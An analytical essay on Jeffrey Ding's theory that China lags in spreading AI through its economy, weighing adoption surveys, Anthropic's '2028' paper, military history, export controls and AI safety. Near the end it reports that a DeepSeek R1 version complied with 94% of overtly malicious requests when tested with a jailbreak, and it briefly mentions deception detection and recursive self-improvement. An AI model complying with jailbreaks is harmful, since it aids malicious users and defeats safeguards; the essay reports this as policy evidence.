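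China's AI Plus initiative promotes the integration of AI across the economy, alongside investment in core industries and support for open-source platforms. This is much closer to Ding's advice than the 2017 plan he studied in his first report, which aimed at leadership in innovation. Beijing has therefore noticed the problem, but the plan is evidence only of its intentions. Ding's theory also requires adaptation over a long period, and Chinese industrial support can be brief. CSIS reports that 34% of supported industries receive help for only one year, while 24.5% receive it for more than a decade.

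Cheap open models are a stronger argument. A Chinese firm can download a capable model, adapt it and run it without paying an American company. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* says that DeepSeek's free model removed cost barriers and that its use was strongest in China and a few other countries. Ding had identified cost as one of the main obstacles in 2023, when he told the Senate committee that language models were not yet cost-effective for small and medium-sized Chinese businesses.

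Foreign firms can download the same models, though. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. By Ding's reasoning, it doesn't matter where a technology came from, so Airbnb's use of Qwen helps spread AI through the American economy. Open models may speed up adoption everywhere without giving China a lead.

The most striking figures are for factory robots. In 2024 China had 2,027,200 in operation and the United States had 393,700. Ding's 2023 testimonies, citing Chinese reports from 2019 and 2020, listed industrial robots among the technologies that Chinese businesses were slow to adopt. That claim now looks out of date. But China has about 4.4 times as many working-age people, so its lead per working-age person is only about 16%. Many factory robots also repeat fixed movements and use little or no AI. Even so, installing two million of them required engineers to redesign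 many production lines, which is the kind of work Ding thinks China does poorly.

### What the adoption surveys count

Surveys of AI use differ on which country is ahead. CSIS compares a survey of organisations by the software company SAS and Coleman Parkes Research, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, and Microsoft's estimate of individual users. The table adds later figures from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026).

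| Survey or estimate | What it counts | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Respondents regularly using AI for work | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
| Microsoft, first half of 2025 | People aged 15–64 who used a generative AI product | 15.4% | 26.3% |
| Microsoft, second half of 2025 | The same | 16.3% | 28.3% |
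| Microsoft, first quarter of 2026 | The same | 16.4% | 31.3% |

An organisation can truthfully say that it uses generative AI after one team has experimented with it. The SAS result therefore shows that interest in China was wide, but it shows little about how much difference the technology had made. In the same survey, American organisations were slightly more likely to have fully implemented generative AI.

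CSIS reads the McKinsey survey as showing that Chinese respondents are more likely than North Americans to use AI regularly for work (25% to 15%), but less likely to use it both for work and personally (31% to 42%). The first pair of figures must cover people who use AI only for work, because the two figures for each region add up to its total, 56% for China and 57% for North America. The shares who use AI for work at all are therefore practically equal.

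Microsoft's figures are the most favourable to Ding. America's lead in the share of working-age people using AI grew from 10.9 percentage points in early 2025 to 14.9 a year later. *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家 on Microsoft's next release, puts the American share at 33.0% in the second quarter of 2026. China still has more users because its population is much larger, with about 160 million against 69 million Americans in the first quarter, but the share matters more for a country's productivity.

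There are good reasons to distrust Microsoft's estimate for China. THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) explains that Microsoft starts with anonymous usage data from more than a billion Windows devices and adjusts for people who use other devices. If many Chinese people use chatbots only on their phones, the estimate depends heavily on that adjustment. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that Microsoft's coverage is limited in parts of China, which makes the estimate less certain.

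The latest figures also look odd. China's share rose by 0.1 points in the first quarter of 2026, while every other economy on Microsoft's list gained at least 0.4. This left China below India and level with Guatemala and Peru, which is hard to believe of a country with 1.1 billion internet users and several of the world's best free models. Microsoft is probably missing many Chinese users, but it would have to be missing nearly half of them for the two countries to be equal.

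Microsoft's ranking also casts doubt on the share of people using AI as a measure of national strength. If a low share reveals a diffusion deficit, the United States has one too. It has the strongest models but came 21st, while the United Arab Emirates came first with 70.1%.

### Trying a chatbot and changing a firm

In his essay on the implementation gap, Ding distinguishes casual experimentation with AI from serious adoption. This is his answer to surveys that show China ahead, and it applies equally to surveys that show it behind. He cites a 2024 survey by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism in which only 7% of American respondents and 1% of Japanese respondents used ChatGPT every day. Many people in the six countries surveyed had tried generative AI only once or twice. Ding says the implementation gap is not unique to China.

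Suppose two insurance companies adopt AI. In the first, clerks use a chatbot to draft letters. The second redesigns its claims department so that software reads each claim and settles the simple ones, while clerks handle disputes. Both companies would report using AI in a survey, and employees of both would count as users in Microsoft's data. Only the second has made the sort of complementary change that Ding's theory requires. Its managers also had to connect the model to old records, decide who is responsible for mistakes and retrain the staff.

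Ding's best evidence on this deeper kind of adoption in China is a report by Leiphone, which he translated in September 2023. Leiphone described an "impassable chasm" between large models and their use in industry. Models performed poorly on specialised tasks, adapting them took expensive labour, and buyers could not tell which of the many models was best. Better and cheaper models have since eased the first two problems, but a wider choice of models could make it even harder for buyers to identify the best one.

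Ding had not changed his mind by October 2025, when he replied to Drezner and colleagues. The short-lived boom in DeepSeek servers is a newer example of adoption that produces impressive sales figures but changes little. Many buyers had wanted the servers mainly for publicity. This example covers only one product, though, and American companies also buy AI tools that their employees barely use.

Recent evidence does not show that China leads in adopting AI, despite the quality of its models, so a diffusion deficit remains plausible. But the evidence gives much less support to Ding's 2023 claim that China's diffusion capacity is far behind America's. Firms in the two countries report similar use of AI, the largest measured gap is based on doubtful data, and China has automated its factories on a very large scale.

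Productivity would be a better test than any of these surveys, since trying a chatbot does little to raise it. Ding reports that China's annual productivity growth fell from 2.8% in the decade before the global financial crisis to 0.7% between 2009 and 2018. Another set of estimates shows productivity falling by an average of 0.5% a year from 2010 to 2017. He attributes the slowdown partly to wasteful spending on infrastructure, and notes that productivity growth slowed in other countries too. These figures predate ChatGPT. If AI spreads as slowly as earlier general-purpose technologies did, its effect on Chinese productivity may not be clear for many years.

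## Whether AI will spread slowly, and what follows for export controls and safety

If AI takes decades to change the Chinese and American economies, schools and ordinary engineers will matter more than which country has the best model this year. If it takes two or three years, there is no time to train those engineers. Ding calls these two scenarios the diffusion marathon and the innovation sprint. In the sprint, the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, gains a lasting technological lead and a decisive military advantage. In the marathon, both countries spread AI through their economies over decades, with no finish line. In *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), an essay for the American think tank RAND, Ding says the United States is preparing for the sprint when it should be preparing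 for the marathon.

### The case for a sprint

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the company that makes the Claude models, argues for urgency. Anthropic expects AI comparable to a "country of geniuses in a data center" by 2028.

The argument starts with chips, because a company with more computing power can train larger models and run more experiments, which help it find better methods. This advantage compounds as models do more of the research. The United States and its allies have far more chips than China. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

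Chinese models are nevertheless only months behind. Anthropic attributes this to Chinese talent, smuggled chips, access to American chips in foreign data centres, and "distillation", in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it stopped the smuggling, the access through foreign data centres and the distillation.

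A lead that short matters only if governments can use new models quickly. Anthropic says a military could take "weeks, not years" to field a new capability in autonomous targeting, drone swarms or finding software flaws. Its best example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave to selected partners in April 2026. With the model's help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic warns that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure.

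The paper doesn't perfectly fit Ding's picture of a sprint. Anthropic rejects the idea of a finish line and warns that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster. But Anthropic still ranks model intelligence above adoption, because it expects the decisive changes within a few years.

### Ding's reply to Anthropic

Ding responded two weeks later in issue 360 of his ChinAI newsletter. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares the paper to religious doctrine and disputes seven of its assumptions.

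He begins with the timeline. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted transformative AI in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic now says it will have arrived by 2028, which Ding treats as a postponement, joking that AGI is always two years away. This is a little unfair, since "by 2028" is compatible with the earlier dates. Past forecasts that proved premature are a good reason to doubt the latest one, but they don't prove it wrong.

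Ding's main objection is that even if the forecast were right, economies and armies would still need many years to absorb powerful models, as they did with earlier general-purpose technologies.

Ding also rejects the claim that China would win on adoption if its models were nearly as good as America's. He says his work on the diffusion deficit "thoroughly debunks" it, but the evidence on Chinese adoption is too mixed to support such a strong statement. Anthropic, however, gives little evidence for the claim beyond Beijing's plans to promote adoption.

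He is more persuasive when he argues that the choice between democratic and authoritarian AI is a false one. The American start-up Perplexity, for example, has offered its subscribers a model from China's Moonshot AI. When American companies offer Chinese models, it is hard to see how Chinese success in AI would by itself spread Chinese political values. This argument is weaker against Anthropic's worries about hacking and about surveillance inside China.

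Ding concedes that Chinese rules on reporting software flaws might give the state early access to flaws discovered by a Chinese equivalent of Mythos, though he finds the rules ambiguous and doubts that AI will help attackers more than defenders. He also warns that restricting distillation could hurt American developers, and notes that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books, but neither point shows how much Chinese laboratories gain from distillation.

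### How electricity changed armies

Ding relies on the history of electricity for military timelines. In *Engines of power*, a 2023 article, he and Dafoe traced its effects on warfare from the mid-nineteenth century. Armies and navies gained searchlights, telephones, radio and better control of their guns, rather than the electric shocks and destructive rays that commentators at the time expected. They also gained indirectly, because electrified factories could produce more weapons.

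Navies were slow to adopt radio. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888 and the Royal Navy had wireless sets in 1900, but its global network was still patchy in 1914. The US Navy could have begun adopting radio in 1899 but took another 15 years to integrate it fully, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship.

The benefits also went mainly to countries with strong civilian industries. Russia's military sponsored electrical research and trained specialists, but the country had no leading electrical companies and imported critical parts. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans learned Russian marching orders from poorly protected messages, and Russia was heavily defeated.

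Russia was also poorer than Britain, which could explain the failure without any theory about electricity. To check this, Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines, which depended more on a small group of specialists than on a broad industrial base. Russia came much closer to Britain in submarines. They conclude that a general-purpose technology may strengthen the leading militaries instead of helping others catch up. If AI followed electricity's timetable, counting from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its full military effects might not appear until around the 2050s.

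That date is very uncertain because it is based on one technology, electricity, and Ding and Dafoe acknowledge evidence that newer general-purpose technologies have raised productivity sooner. If AI took half as long as electricity did, the date would move to the early 2030s.

Their history is also consistent with part of Anthropic's claim. Russia jammed Japanese naval radio in 1904, four years after the British fleet adopted wireless. A single application can therefore affect a war long before electricity, or AI, has transformed a whole military. Anthropic's examples are single applications, and an army can copy new software onto equipment it already owns.

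Ding replies that people have overhyped AI's role in drones. His paper "Machine Failing" (2024) gives another reason for caution. It examines military accidents, including the American shootdown of an Iranian airliner in 1988 and Patriot missile strikes on friendly forces in 2003. Ding argues that such accidents can result from software design decisions made years earlier, when contractors got little input from the soldiers who would use the system. Fielding an AI model within weeks leaves less time to find such flaws. Governments may still do it, particularly for hacking, where Firefox's experience shows that a capable software team can use a new model almost at once. Changing an army's supply system would take much longer.

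### How fast AI is moving in late 2026

Arguments about timelines often mix up how fast models improve, how fast people start using them, and how fast productivity or military power changes.

Models are improving very fast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of whether AI is speeding up AI research. METR, an independent evaluator, spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up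 to help from AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

Counts of AI-written code make AI's effect look more dramatic. Anthropic reported an eightfold increase in code, but Thomas Kwa of METR argues that this does not mean eight times as much research. Suppose an engineer spends half the week writing code and half deciding what to build. If AI makes the coding instant but each program still needs as much thought, the engineer can at most double the number of worthwhile programs. Any further code must be less valuable, unless AI also speeds up the thinking. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his analysis.

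Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, draws a much more alarming conclusion from METR's findings. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors, less than a year away. METR did not predict this, but it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. Ding's joke about AGI already looks dated after only six months. One reader of issue 360, who admired Ding's book, had already complained that Ding did not take rapid improvement seriously.

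People have also taken up AI much faster than households and factories took up electricity. Microsoft estimates that about a third of working-age Americans used generative AI by mid-2026, less than four years after ChatGPT appeared. Ding puts little weight on businesses' own reports of using AI. In a June 2026 interview with the bank UBS, he preferred to track job advertisements for people who can apply AI and how many tokens (the small units of text that models process) different industries use. Job advertisements show where firms are investing in new skills, while heavy token use may be wasteful or recreational.

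Ding's position is strongest on how quickly organisations change. In ChinAI he describes an OpenAI team that built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time, its three engineers spent every Friday cleaning up "AI slop". Their main job became designing the environment AI agents worked in and building feedback loops to monitor them. Ding asks how long such a reorganisation would take across an economy if even three experts at an AI company found it demanding.

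The same example can support the opposite conclusion, since three people built a whole product this way. It also points to the most serious challenge to Ding's theory, which is that AI can do some of its own adaptation. Electric motors could not redesign the factories that used them, but a capable model could connect itself to a company's old records, write the missing software and train the staff. If so, a shortage of engineers would slow adoption much less than it did in the past, and Ding's emphasis on skill infrastructure would be less justified.

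Some obstacles would remain even with better models, including unsettled legal responsibility for AI's mistakes, the need to build new production lines and naval officers' reluctance to give up authority. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan combine the two views. They expect rapid progress and take the automation of AI research seriously, but think that changes in people and organisations will do more to set the pace of AI's effects. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. METR's evidence comes largely from tasks with checkable answers.

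Productivity figures can't yet be used to tell which side is right, because both views could explain weak growth in 2026. Ding expects a long delay, and Anthropic expects the largest changes to come from models that did not exist when it wrote. A large and lasting rise in productivity before 2030 would be strong evidence against Ding's view, but only if it occurred across many industries and not just among software companies, which have the least to reorganise.

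Rapid progress in AI weakens Ding's case for ignoring short timelines and makes a four-decade lag look unlikely. It does not refute his claim that a country must reorganise its firms and public services to get most of AI's economic benefit.

### What the timeline means for export controls

American export controls restrict the sale of advanced AI chips, and the equipment to make them, to China. Ding worries that these controls push China to develop its own advanced chips and to build supply chains that future American restrictions cannot reach. In ChinAI, he says these drawbacks matter more, and the benefits are smaller, if AI takes at least a decade to have a major effect.

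Suppose, using invented dates, that the controls hold China back until 2034, when its own chip industry catches up. If AI transforms military power in 2029, the controls will be holding China back in the decisive years. If the main effects come in 2040, the United States will have gained a temporary lead and helped create a permanent competitor. Two people who agree about how the controls affect China's access to chips can therefore disagree about the policy because they expect AI's main effects at different times.

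Anthropic answers that Beijing was already spending heavily on chips, and had launched its Made in China 2025 plan and a national chip fund years before the controls. China still cannot get the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest chip patterns, and it cannot make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Anthropic also reports that an executive at a large Chinese cloud company dismissed the idea that buying American chips would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency.

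This shows that China would have tried to build its own chips even without export controls, though they may have made it try harder. The forecasts for Huawei also stop at 2027, but Ding is worried about the 2030s. Anthropic's argument is stronger for the present, when Chinese companies are clearly short of computing power.

Defenders of the controls also argue that they could help the United States even if AI spreads as slowly as Ding expects, for as long as China lacks good substitutes for the restricted chips. Companies need chips to run models for customers as well as to train them, so a shortage can slow adoption throughout the economy. Ding told UBS that restricted access to chips is one reason Chinese laboratories invest less than American ones, though he thought weak demand from Chinese businesses was perhaps more important.

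It is hard to judge how well the export controls work. Anthropic calls them "incredibly successful" and attributes China's strong models to loopholes. Stricter enforcement would test that explanation. If Chinese laboratories stayed only months behind without smuggled chips, foreign data centres or distillation, the case for a 12-to-24-month lead would fail. Kimi K3 appeared while the loopholes were still open, so its success does not show whether Anthropic's explanation is right.

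### Ding's advice for the United States

Ding wants the United States to put more effort into adopting AI. In CSIS's *U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, a conversation from March 2025, he recommends more places to train AI engineers, partnerships between government and business, and help for small and medium-sized firms. He also wants to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science and technology until 1995.

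Ding told UBS that a useful AI engineer can take a freely available model, adjust it with industry data and show how a company could use it. Countries then need ways to pass on such knowledge. Ding admires Germany's Fraunhofer institutes, which bring applied research to businesses, and American rules that make it fairly easy for university researchers to start companies.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan identifies slow adoption as a major obstacle, as Ding does. But in an interview in the South China Morning Post's *China vs. USA* (2026), he compared its approach to treating a sprained ankle while the patient bleeds to death. He thinks the administration has done far more to damage America's long-term ability to spread AI than to improve it.

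Ding mainly objects to restrictions on foreign students and cuts to higher education, including weaker support for community colleges. Access to software engineers from around the world helped the United States outpace Japan in computing. The cuts to community colleges seem especially harmful under Ding's theory, which depends on the ordinary technicians these colleges train. He still told UBS that the United States has a "much larger margin to fail" than China.

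His advice would come too late if Anthropic's timeline is right, since a student who enters college in 2026 will graduate in 2030. Help for small firms could work sooner, and would be useful on either timeline because businesses will need to adapt to AI whenever it becomes powerful. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin likewise criticises the belief that America's only rational strategy is to move as fast as possible while denying China chips.

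### Whether a larger American lead makes AI safer

Anthropic argues that a close race tempts companies to release models before testing them properly and makes governments reluctant to regulate. It also points to weaker safeguards in China. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. When the American government tested a version of DeepSeek's R1 with a common jailbreaking technique, the model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

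Ding is not convinced that a large American lead would produce safer AI. He cites a mathematical model by Armstrong and colleagues of teams racing to build AI. In the model, when teams keep their progress private, adding more teams raises the danger at low levels of capability and reduces it at high levels. This result concerns the number of competitors, not the size of the leader's advantage, so it does little to refute Anthropic's argument. A simpler objection is that a two-year lead over China would not stop Anthropic, OpenAI and Google from rushing to beat each other.

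Ding also thinks tighter chip controls would make cooperation with China harder. This could matter if governments come to rely on devices inside chips to verify how other countries use AI. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts but expects them to go best when the United States is well ahead.

Ding's 2024 study of nuclear safety suggests that a country's technological lead is not enough to ensure that safety technologies spread. Preventing an accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosion benefits everyone, yet the United States has not always helped other countries do it. It shared basic safety technologies with the Soviet Union between 1961 and 1963 and complex ones with Russia between 1994 and 2007, but withheld complex ones from China in the 1990s and from Pakistan between 1998 and 2003.

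Ding attributes the difference to how complex the safeguards are. A government can explain a simple safeguard without revealing much about its weapons. To share a complex one, its scientists have to pass on practical knowledge that they can't fully write down, so they must work closely with the other country's scientists without giving away secrets. American and Russian scientists built enough trust to do this. Relations between Washington and Moscow were also unusually good for part of that period, so technical cooperation may be only part of the reason they succeeded. For AI, the study implies that countries could exchange lists of dangerous behaviours fairly easily, while sharing methods for detecting deception inside an advanced model would require longer contact between researchers.

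Companies can sometimes improve each other's safety when governments cannot. In 2026 Ding and Dennis Li examined why China has a remarkable safety record in civil aviation and nuclear power, although many analysts had thought major accidents likely there. They compared these industries with the chemical industry and emphasised shared reputation, because an accident at one nuclear plant can turn the public against every plant. International industry associations therefore have a reason to help weaker members raise their standards, and they protect those members from public shaming. Certification clubs instead set strict standards and deny benefits to companies outside the club.

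AI companies would have the same incentive if the public blamed the whole industry for one company's accident. Ding told UBS that a single prominent failure could set back adoption for years, so American developers might gain from helping Chinese developers test their models. They would have much less reason to help if customers blamed only the company responsible or switched from Chinese models to American ones.
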